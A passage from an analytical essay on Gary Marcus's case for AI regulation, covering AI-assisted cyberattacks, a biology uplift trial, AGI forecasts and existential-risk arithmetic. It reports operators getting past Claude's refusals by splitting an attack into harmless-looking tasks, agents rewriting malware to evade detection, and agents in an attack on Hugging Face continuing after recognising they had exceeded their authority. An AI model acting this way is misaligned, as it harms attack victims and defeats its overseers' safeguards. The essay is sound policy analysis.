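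The operators also benefited from a different kind of unreliability, in that Claude did not always refuse harmful requests. Anthropic had trained it to refuse this sort of work, but the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude's failure to refuse made the attack possible, even though its fabrications made it harder. An AI system that was better at hacking but no better at refusing would have been more useful to them.

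By September 2026, Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to criminals and individuals. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, broke into one software company and reached the data of about 200 of its customers. Over about 34 hours, they then took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organizations. Anthropic said AI agents had done nearly all of the work. A Russian-speaking espionage operator had agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rewrite the malware until it went undetected.

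Anthropic concluded that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Similarly, when it analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, it found that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they coordinated AI rather than by their technical skill.

Anthropic chose its most notable cases, though, and it can see only what people do with its own models. The National (2026) quotes a social media user who complained that the media repeat Anthropic claims that nobody can verify. That criticism is fair for a figure like "80 to 90%," which outsiders can't recalculate, but it is less persuasive as a reason to dismiss the attacks altogether, since Microsoft had published its own report in July on one of the Russian-speaking operator's methods.

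AISI's tests provide independent evidence of what the models can do, though in easier conditions. Its researchers built a simulated corporate network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, which they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

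AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure the improvement precisely. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time by chance. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and this is important additional evidence that it improved.

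If the improvement was real, it need not have been large at any single step. Assuming that all 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, the success rate for each would have been:

0.3<sup>1/32</sup> ≈ 0.963 in April, and 0.6<sup>1/32</sup> ≈ 0.984 in May

Raising reliability by about two percentage points per step would have doubled the number of complete attacks. This is only an illustration, because the real steps varied in difficulty, but it shows how a modest gain in reliability can make a long attack much more likely to succeed.

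*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an earlier study of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found that results improved as models used more computation, with no sign of leveling off. An attacker with more money can therefore get further with the same model.

AISI's simulations left out much of what makes a real attack difficult. The model started inside a network that nobody was defending, and setting off a security alert had no consequences. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Errors should still help the defenders of such a system, because a careless move can reveal the attacker before the attack is complete. A small business with outdated software and nobody watching its network has much less protection.

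Developers can ban an account after they detect misuse, as Anthropic did in these cases, but they can't do this when people run a model on their own computers. In AISI's internal tests in 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones in cybersecurity. AISI later found a narrower gap but warned that this did not show whether such models would match Mythos Preview's recent jump.

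### Biological weapons

AI errors probably give the most protection in biology. Making a virus takes many physical steps, and it may take days to learn whether a step has worked. Much of the skill lies in handling equipment and judging whether cells look healthy, which is hard to learn from text. A beginner may also not know enough to recognize bad advice.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much LLMs help people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of their 153 participants, who were mostly undergraduates, access to the internet and the leading LLMs of summer 2025, with the LLMs' biological safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without LLMs. Participants worked for eight weeks, without guidance, on tasks modeled on building a virus from its genetic sequence,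 using a type of virus common in gene therapy.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and participants with LLMs were no better than those without at requesting the correct ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

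This result is reassuring, but less so than the two percentages suggest. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the LLM group to finish. Only nine participants in total did, so the data were compatible with LLMs cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. If LLMs had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

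Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the LLM group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The LLM group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added after the trial, they estimated that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

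A real attempt could be easier or harder than the trial. The participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, and a novice could fail at any of these. But they had only four hours of training in using LLMs and could not study outside the laboratory. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

They also suggested that experts get more from LLMs because they can ask better questions and recognize wrong answers. A trained biologist who wanted to cause harm might therefore benefit from a model that would only confuse a beginner. The trial had no such participants, so it provides little reassurance about them.

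Developers have been more worried than the trial's main result would suggest. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, one of the models available to participants, under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that Anthropic had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons and had added stronger restrictions on such research to its latest models.

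"Could have led" is Anthropic's judgement, and it doesn't show how close anyone came to a weapon. Still, the two kinds of evidence are compatible. Hong and colleagues measured what beginners achieved with 2025 models, while Anthropic has to decide what to allow from much stronger models whose users may include experts. A company can reasonably add safeguards before a trial proves they are necessary, given how many people a successful attack could kill.

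### Where errors still protect the public

| Domain | What the wrongdoer needs | Do AI errors protect the public? | What has changed since 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | Fluent text and a large audience | Very little, since false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones | AI now beats expert persuaders in experiments, but nobody has measured a decisive effect on a national election |
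| Fraud | A few people who believe the message | Little in mass scams; more when the victim knows the person being imitated | The FBI has begun to count losses linked to AI, but their cause is uncertain |
| Cyberattacks | One success before a defender reacts | Probably on well-defended networks; much less on weak ones | Models have gone from struggling with beginner tasks in 2024 to completing simulated attacks |
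| Biological weapons | Many correct physical steps, often with slow feedback | Probably for beginners using the models of mid-2025; less for experts | Developers are more worried, but the best trial used older models |

The answer has changed most clearly for cyberattacks. In 2023, a critic could reasonably have told Marcus that LLMs were too clumsy to carry out a serious attack on their own. That objection is much weaker now that the models are more reliable, even though they still make things up. The argument for guarding against misuse therefore doesn't depend on Marcus's complaint that LLMs are unreliable, and in cybersecurity it gets stronger as they improve.

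## Whether AGI is still far off, and whether the case for rules depends on it

AI's rapid progress in cyberattacks is a reason to recheck Marcus's other claim, that AGI is far off. Since 2023, he has made enough forecasts with specific dates for outsiders to judge his record.

### Forecasts and bets

Marcus has tried for years to get Elon Musk to bet on his AI predictions. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk over his optimism about AGI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against this in an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor was willing to raise the stake to $10 million. The deadline passed without such a system. Marcus (2026) responded in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* to a newer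 prediction, that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He had offered Musk a million dollars each time and heard nothing back.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to a bet with Marcus. Their *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks. Ordinary adults can do four of them: following the plot of an unfamiliar film, doing the same with a novel, writing short biographies without inventing anything, and learning almost any new video game within hours. Two require expert skill: writing legal briefs with no invented cases and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The other four are at the limits of human ability: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that software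 can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027, as judged by people both men accept. He put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, so the bet favors him only if his chance of winning is above about 91%. Marcus would have had reason to accept even if he thought he would probably lose, and the two men warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

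The bet is a poor test of whether AGI has arrived. To complete eight tasks, an AI system must do at least two of the four hardest, which very few people can do. It could match most professionals at most work and still fall short. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts from a definition of AGI he had helped develop to this list, parts of which look more like superintelligence. The list dates from 2024, so he did not invent it to exclude the latest models, but Forrester is right that it sets a high bar.

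On 2 September 2026, Marcus thought AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten. He has bet money on the outcome, and the judges have not ruled. He wrote this a day before OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable public model.

| Date | Marcus's forecast or bet | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AGI in perhaps 50 years, as a loose guess | Too early to judge |
| April 2024 | No AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Correct; Musk never took the bet |
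| December 2024 | AI will do fewer than eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |
| For 2025 | No AGI, and no single system that does more than four of the ten tasks | Correct, by his own count |
| For 2026 and 2027 | No AGI in either year | Open |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview will score under 20%, perhaps under 10%, on a test of freelance work | No score for that model; the best published score is 16.1% |

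In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus sorted his forecasts by confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence ones as correct. Some were easy, such as his prediction that copyright lawsuits would continue. He has also admitted that he was "flat out wrong about investors," whom he hadn't expected to keep funding OpenAI so generously, and that AI misinformation had done less damage than he feared.

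Marcus predicted, with low confidence, that 2025 might bring a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important causal role. This forecast matters more for regulation, and the espionage campaign that used Claude Code, which Anthropic detected that September, arguably fulfilled it.

Marcus's predictions about the AI industry's finances are weaker evidence about how far off AGI is, because investors can lose money on a technology that works. He expected people to remember 2025 as the peak of a bubble, and in November 2026, after a sharp fall in share prices, he wrote that the bubble "may finally have popped" (Marcus, 2026). A crash could still slow AI by leaving less money for chips.

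Correctly predicting each year that AGI won't arrive that year would not show that it is decades away. Someone who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year would make the same prediction, and would have a 73% chance of being right three years in a row. They would also think AGI more likely than not to arrive within seven years. Marcus has been right about the near term, but many people with much shorter timelines agreed with him about that.

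### What newer tests measure

METR defines a model's time horizon as how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. In May 2026, METR reported that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%. METR had too few long tasks to measure horizons beyond 16 hours reliably.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus replied to people alarmed by the result. He thought people could learn nothing about reliability, which he considers generative AI's main problem, from a 50% success rate, and he pointed out that there were no data for 95% or 99% success. The tasks were all in software development, and even in that field an engineer may oversee projects that last months or years.

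A rough calculation shows how much the success rate matters. If a fatal mistake were equally likely in every minute of work, a model that succeeds 80% of the time at 186 minutes would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about

186 × ln(0.99) / ln(0.80) ≈ 8 minutes

This is only an illustration, since real mistakes don't occur so evenly, but it shows how the same model can look like a tireless engineer to someone who checks its work and a liability to someone who can't.

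But a higher standard may only delay progress. Marcus conceded that the 80% curve has the same general shape as the 50% one. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, an 8-minute horizon would reach 3 hours in 18 to 20 months.

Marcus doubts that the doubling will continue. He calls this kind of extrapolation the "trillion pound baby fallacy," because a baby that doubles its weight in four months won't keep doing so until college. Energy or chips could run short, and methods that work in programming, where a computer can check the answer, might not work elsewhere. These are plausible reasons for a slowdown, but we can't tell from them whether it will come next year or after AGI.

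ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing his oldest complaint, that neural networks fail on unfamiliar material. It puts a model into small game-like environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September with the same standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test). Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. It also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

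This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that today's methods can't handle anything new. However, games have fixed rules and quick feedback, which much ordinary work lacks. The test also doesn't measure how often Astra invents facts in a report or ignores an instruction, so it is better evidence about AGI than about safety.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 freelance projects worth a combined $144,000, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each AI result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best score rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months, with Anthropic's Fable 5 scoring highest. That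 is an increase from 6 projects to about 39.

Marcus can point out that the best AI still fails on five projects out of six, and his opponents that its score has risen more than sixfold. Some of the gain came from better software around the models. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that such tasks are too well defined and self-contained for even a very high score to show that AI could take over a whole profession. A freelancer, for example, also has to find clients and work out what they want.

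### Symbols and the speed of progress

Marcus accepts that some of these advances are real, but he disputes what caused them. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he identifies that advance as Claude Code. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." Leaked source code showed that one component, with 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, was built from the if-then rules of older AI.

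The leak shows that Anthropic used such rules, but not how much they helped. Almost all software contains if-then rules, including the software around much weaker agents. A fair test would vary the model and the surrounding software separately. The ARC-AGI-3 results come close to that. Newer models raised the score from 0.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, and a different harness then raised Astra's score to 99.9%. The software around a model clearly matters, but it can't explain the first increase.

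Marcus has a better argument from what Astra did during the test. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar environments into compact symbolic world models, writing the game's mechanics as logical rules in a shorthand it had developed itself. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums user gleem quotes Marcus as saying that Astra looked like a genuine advance and that its use of symbolic world models was "extraordinarily vindicating."

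It may vindicate his view of what AI needs, but it undermines his reason for expecting AGI to take a long time, which is that world models are hard to build. If a trained model can write its own world models, at least for small games, researchers may not need to build them by hand.

Marcus could be right that AGI needs symbolic methods but wrong about when it will arrive. In his article on Claude Code, he wrote that the first of four steps he had proposed in 2020 had happened and that the other three would follow in time. By his own account of what AGI needs, these steps should bring it closer. He partly acknowledged this when he predicted that his forecasts for 2026 would be less accurate than those for 2025, because the field had become more open to new ideas.

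### How far apart the forecasts are

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts gave a median chance of 80%. Combining the experts' two answers gives a rough overall probability:

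0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or a 40% chance of AGI by 2050

The institute's definition is also demanding, since it requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave much earlier dates. They expected "weakly general AI," which has to pass a short list of tests, in August 2028. They expected the "first general AI system," which has a stricter definition that includes assembling a model car, in October 2032.

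Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has several times made his forecast for AGI earlier. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, he expected it in five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 the following May, and in two to three years by October 2026. He has also admitted that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public pay attention, which is a reason to be careful with his dates.

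Others think AGI is already here. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced its arrival in September, and Marcus complained that he had offered "no evidence and no definitions." Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that such claims confuse high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world. That is a fair objection to Huang but a weaker reason to expect AGI to take decades, since scores have been rising on tests designed to measure flexibility.

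Marcus's forecast that AGI won't arrive by the end of 2027 is still reasonable. His guess of 50 years, or 2073, now looks too late, though not impossible. Lawmakers can't assume that AGI is imminent, given the experts' dates, or that they have decades to prepare, given the results of 2026.

### The same argument on a short timeline

None of the five premises in Marcus's case for regulation gives a date for AGI. If companies built AGI in 2029 with methods much like today's, some of his premises would need new evidence, while others would become stronger.

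Marcus's first premise, that AI breaks down on unfamiliar material, would no longer hold for AGI, which would handle such material about as well as people do. Part of his second premise would also fail, because a system that capable should invent fewer court cases. But it might still act against its instructions. Marcus has mostly attributed poor control to poor understanding, so he would need a different explanation for a system that understood what it was doing. The attack on Hugging Face suggests one, since some of OpenAI's agents recognized that they were exceeding their authority and continued.

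If AGI were near, the premises about companies in a hurry and about access would both be stronger. The first company to build AGI could earn far more than one with a slightly better chatbot, and people would connect AGI to more systems and check its work less often.

Letting a company be the only judge of its own product would also be harder to defend when the public had more to lose. Outside review, however, requires experts who are able to judge the product. Experts can check a chatbot's legal citations in an afternoon, but they may struggle to evaluate a system that is better than they are at most of their own work.

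Geoffrey Hinton's position shows that the main proposal doesn't depend on AGI being far off. He worries much more than Marcus does about machines becoming smarter than people, yet in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he asks for nearly the same rule. An independent authority like the FDA would require strong statistical evidence, before a model is released, that it does more good than harm. Hinton cited thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, to show that suing a company afterward is a poor substitute for testing. Brundage, who bet on rapid progress, also wants "brakes" on it.

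Expecting AGI soon doesn't necessarily lead to support for regulation, however. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reports that Hassabis opposes writing rules before people understand the technology better, and that he said "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation." He reportedly also warned of a serious security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raised safety standards.

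If AGI were near, Marcus's approach would have less time to work. In his Fortune commentary, he urged investors and countries to make long-term bets on new ideas, because he thought reliable AI would probably require them. Such research might produce a safer design in 15 years, but that would be too late if companies built AGI in three. The "dress rehearsal" he described to Axios would also be less useful if people had only a few years to learn from it.

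Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, helps run LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing AI meant to be safe by design. According to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he also wants companies to stop developing ever more capable systems. That would give his researchers more time to find an alternative.

Marcus has moved in the same direction. In September he was willing to consider a pause that might last for years, until people had much better ideas about regulation and alignment. The wording he endorsed would still allow work on narrow tools and on systems well below the frontier. Researchers would have those years anyway if AGI is far off, but if it is close, governments would have to delay systems that might also do a great deal of good, and Marcus would have to show that the delay was worth it.

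## What a long timeline does to the existential-risk argument

The claim that AGI is decades away does not imply that AGI would not be catastrophic, or that nobody needs to act yet. Knowing when people will build a machine is different from knowing how it will behave, and the right time to prepare depends on how much there is to lose and how long the preparations take. LeCun more or less accepts all three claims, but he has had to argue for them separately, while Marcus accepts only the first.

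People also mean different things by "catastrophe." As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, p(doom) is someone's best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but some people mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilization. An existential catastrophe can be either, provided humanity never recovers. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

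### A smaller risk this decade

Suppose two people agree that AGI, if anyone builds it, has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. One of them gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving within ten years, and the other, a skeptic, gives it 10%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the calculation works the same way with others:

chance that AGI arrives this decade × chance of existential catastrophe if it does

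0.6 × 0.1 = 6%, and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

The long timeline cuts the decade's risk to a sixth, which is a good reason to be less alarmed. But most people would not call a 1% chance of losing everything negligible, and the long timeline only postpones much of the risk. If AGI remains equally likely to arrive in any given year, the skeptic should give it about a 54% chance of arriving by 2100. The risk for the rest of the century is then about 5.4% for the skeptic and 10% for the other person, which is less than a twofold difference.

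A single date can hide the near-term risk. Marcus gave the Senate a loose estimate that AGI might be 50 years away. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 50 years, and the same chance every year until it arrives, it still has about a 13% chance of arriving within ten.

These calculations also assume that AGI would be just as dangerous whenever it arrived. Extra decades might make it safer if researchers used them to learn how to control such systems, or more dangerous if people used them to give machines they did not understand control of power plants and weapons.

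### How long rules take

Rules take time to write and longer to enforce. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. Most of its duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but in July 2026 the National Law Review reported that an amendment had moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. If there are no more delays, enforcement for those systems will begin about seven years after the proposal. The wait is longer if counted from 2018, when an EU expert group started drafting ethical principles.

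The process can take less than seven years. The EU chose to give companies time to comply, and a government can move faster in an emergency, although it may then write worse rules. But someone who expects AGI in ten years and thinks there is plenty of time should say which parts of this process they would skip.

Acting early is worthwhile if

chance that AGI arrives before later rules would be ready × loss that earlier rules would avert > cost of acting early

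Suppose that rules take seven years and a government is deciding whether to start now or in five years. Starting now makes a difference only if AGI arrives between years 7 and 12, because neither set of rules would be ready before year 7 and both would be ready after year 12. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the person who gives AGI 60% within ten years should put about 19% on that window, and the skeptic about 5%. The gap between them narrows to a factor of four because much of the first person's probability falls in the first seven years, when it is already too late for new rules.

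Now suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of causing a recoverable catastrophe costing $100 trillion, slightly less than the world produces in a year, and that the rules would lower this to 9%. For the skeptic, starting now is worth about

0.048 × 0.01 × $100 trillion = $48 billion

and for the other person it is worth about $190 billion. These are invented figures, and they leave out extinction, which nobody knows how to price. They suggest that a skeptic could reasonably support a cheap measure, such as training government experts, and oppose one that held back valuable technology for years. Timelines therefore affect how much it makes sense to spend on early action more than whether any is worthwhile.

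### Russell's case for preparing early

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, testified to the same Senate subcommittee ten weeks after Marcus and agreed with much of his technical diagnosis. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, Russell (2023) wrote that more data and computing power alone were unlikely to produce AGI. He thought it still required several conceptual breakthroughs, including a design that reliably gave a system a consistent world model. His example of what LLMs could not do was LIGO, the observatory physicists built to detect gravitational waves from more than a billion light-years away.

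Russell nevertheless thought that governments should prepare at once, because nobody could predict when the breakthroughs would come. Alan Turing had warned in 1951 about machines taking control, and Russell compared humanity's response to getting an email from aliens who said they would arrive in 50 years and replying, "Humanity is currently out of the office." The analogy depends on the distinction between the three claims, since ignoring the email would be foolish even though the aliens are decades away.

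Russell's historical example was nuclear energy. On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, gave a speech dismissing the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine." According to Russell, Leo Szilard read about it in the next morning's newspaper, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The story shows that an expert can be wrong about a technology the day before someone works out how to build it, but not how often this happens, because people don't retell the cases where the expert was right. Szilard's idea took 12 years and an enormous wartime project to become a bomb. A similar delay after the last conceptual breakthrough in AI would leave enough time to pass a law like the EU's. But Szilard had no existing industry to develop his idea, whereas AI companies already have the money, engineers and data centers to try a new one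 quickly.

Russell's main argument is about the consequences of being wrong. He would rather people prepare too early than too late. That is persuasive when preparation takes few resources and a mistake can't be undone. The argument becomes weaker as preparation takes more resources, and it depends on people knowing what to prepare for.

### The wrong technology

Skeptics' best reply is to the second assumption. Rules or research designed for a machine that doesn't exist yet may not fit the one that is eventually built. LeCun's remark about making turbojets safe in 1930 was a version of this argument, and the history of AI safety offers some support for it. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that discussion of sudden existential catastrophe has mostly been about agents trained through rewards to pursue a goal. In the best-known example, by the philosopher Nick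 Bostrom, a superintelligent AI told to make paperclips kills everyone so that nobody can switch it off.

Then LLMs became the leading technology. Developers train them to imitate human writing instead of giving them a single goal at the start. Russell thought this made things worse because nobody knew what goals the models had picked up. Whether or not he was right, a researcher who had spent ten years on how to word a goal safely would have found that the problem had changed.

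Some of the old theory still applies. It predicted that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things as means to those goals, such as resources and freedom from interference. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have sought information rather than power, but nobody had told them to break into a company to get it.

Both supporters of early regulation and those who would wait can cite the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no special rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which came out the following year, and legislators had to add them. But they had a draft to amend, and they and the officials involved had already spent more than a year on the subject. A government that had waited for ChatGPT would have started without that draft or experience.

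Russell conceded that nobody could yet write a safety test that would prohibit only the systems that posed an existential risk, so he proposed rules about conduct. A system that copied itself, broke into other computers or gave guidance on biological weapons would have to be taken off the market, regardless of how it worked internally. He called these requirements necessary but not sufficient, and hoped they would also push developers to make AI more predictable. Such rules are less likely to target the wrong technology, but a regulator has to catch the behavior in time.

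### Predictable worry

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has another objection to waiting, based on what people expect to believe later. In an essay written soon after GPT-4 came out, he noticed that many people became much more worried about AI whenever they tried a better model. That makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected AI to improve that much, they should have been more worried beforehand.

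He meant that the average of the beliefs someone might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, has to equal their current belief. People can still sometimes predict which way their opinion will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper, can be 99% sure of soon becoming more confident, but there is also a 1% chance of a much larger change the other way.

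This limits how much more worried a person can expect to become. Somebody who puts existential catastrophe at 1% can't consistently think they have more than a 10% chance of putting it at 10% later:

chance of the change × 10% ≤ 1%, so the chance of the change is at most 10%

More generally, the chance that an estimate will ever grow to x times its current size is at most 1/x. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the probability of doom at one in five million. By this rule, anyone who holds that estimate must be at least 99.99% sure that they will never see evidence that raises it above 0.2%.

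With a long timeline, a person's worry can grow over time without being inconsistent, up to a point. Carlsmith describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If they pass the spot where a sign would have marked the river as safe and see no sign, the risk rises to 10%. The passengers could tell in advance that this rise was likely, and it doesn't mean they made a mistake.

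The skeptic in the earlier calculation is in the same position. They put the risk for the decade at 1%, and would raise it to 10% if they learned that AGI was certain to arrive within that time. They give AGI a 10% chance of arriving, the most the rule allows. But if they suspect that they would put the risk at 50% once AGI arrived, their estimate for the decade should already be at least 5%. Carlsmith found a similar problem in his own work. He had put doom by 2070 at 5% and the arrival of sufficiently advanced AI at 65%, which implied only about an 8% risk if the AI arrived, and he realized that he would be more frightened than that.

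His argument assumes that people judge a danger better up close. He admits that this isn't always true, since someone with a phobia of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane. A skeptic can treat fear of AI the same way and still be consistent, provided they expect to keep dismissing that fear when it comes. The rule also applies to pessimists, so anyone who is 99.99% certain of doom must think it almost impossible that they will ever become even slightly hopeful.

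### When the probability is tiny

Skeptics also object to the arithmetic itself. Richards and colleagues compared it to Pascal's wager, because a large enough loss outweighs any probability, however small. The comparison is fair if the probability is around one in five million. At that level, an estimate is mostly a guess about whether one's own reasoning is sound, and it is easy to invent an equally unlikely disaster that the precaution itself might cause. For example, a safety law could conceivably let a dictatorship build AGI first. Nobody can confidently weigh two such small probabilities against each other.

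Most safety advocates don't rely on numbers that small. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading AI researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes much higher. *the basic argument for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims only that reasonable uncertainty allows at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. A 1% chance is too high to make this a Pascal's wager, and people often pay to avoid smaller risks.

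A reader replied to the post that superintelligence is very unlikely to arrive in any particular decade because there are so many decades in which it could. That is a poor starting point in 2026, when companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build such a system and their models improve every few months, though it would be a good one for someone who knew nothing about AI. The reply does show that even "at least 1%" needs evidence. The post's 1% is also the chance that superintelligence arrives, so the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe is smaller.

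The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, questions whether AI risk should be expressed as a single probability. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses the example of a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6, and more rolls of an imaginary die won't narrow that range, because we don't know what is on those three sides. CSET thinks uncertainty about AI risk is mostly of this kind, and suggests reporting both what the evidence supports and what it leaves possible.

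Giving p(doom) as a range would make debates about it more honest, since two people with the same evidence might be quoting opposite ends of one range. A legislator whose range runs from 0.1% to 20% still has to decide what to do, but can ask which measures have benefits that would outweigh their drawbacks at 0.1% and which would be reckless to omit at 20%. If a measure made sense across the whole range, the case for it would not depend on agreeing on a probability.

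### When skeptics and worriers compared forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about existential risk from AI. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people who were concerned about the risk, and it published the results in March 2024. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the institute found through the wider effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

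Participants had eight weeks to read, make forecasts, and argue online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind and that events would mostly settle by 2030. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defined existential catastrophe very strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or an economy below $1 trillion a year. The skeptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause this by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%, but several of those who lowered theirs credited the attention AI risk had received since GPT-4 came out, rather than anything the skeptics had said.

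| Median forecast | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

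If the gap had been about whether anything like AGI would arrive this century, the skeptics should have given it a much lower chance. They gave it a slightly higher one. Dividing each group's first figure by its second gives a rough idea of how dangerous they thought such AI would be:

0.12% / 0.90 ≈ 0.13%, and 20% / 0.88 ≈ 23%

If the skeptics had adopted the other group's 88%, their estimate of existential catastrophe would hardly have moved.

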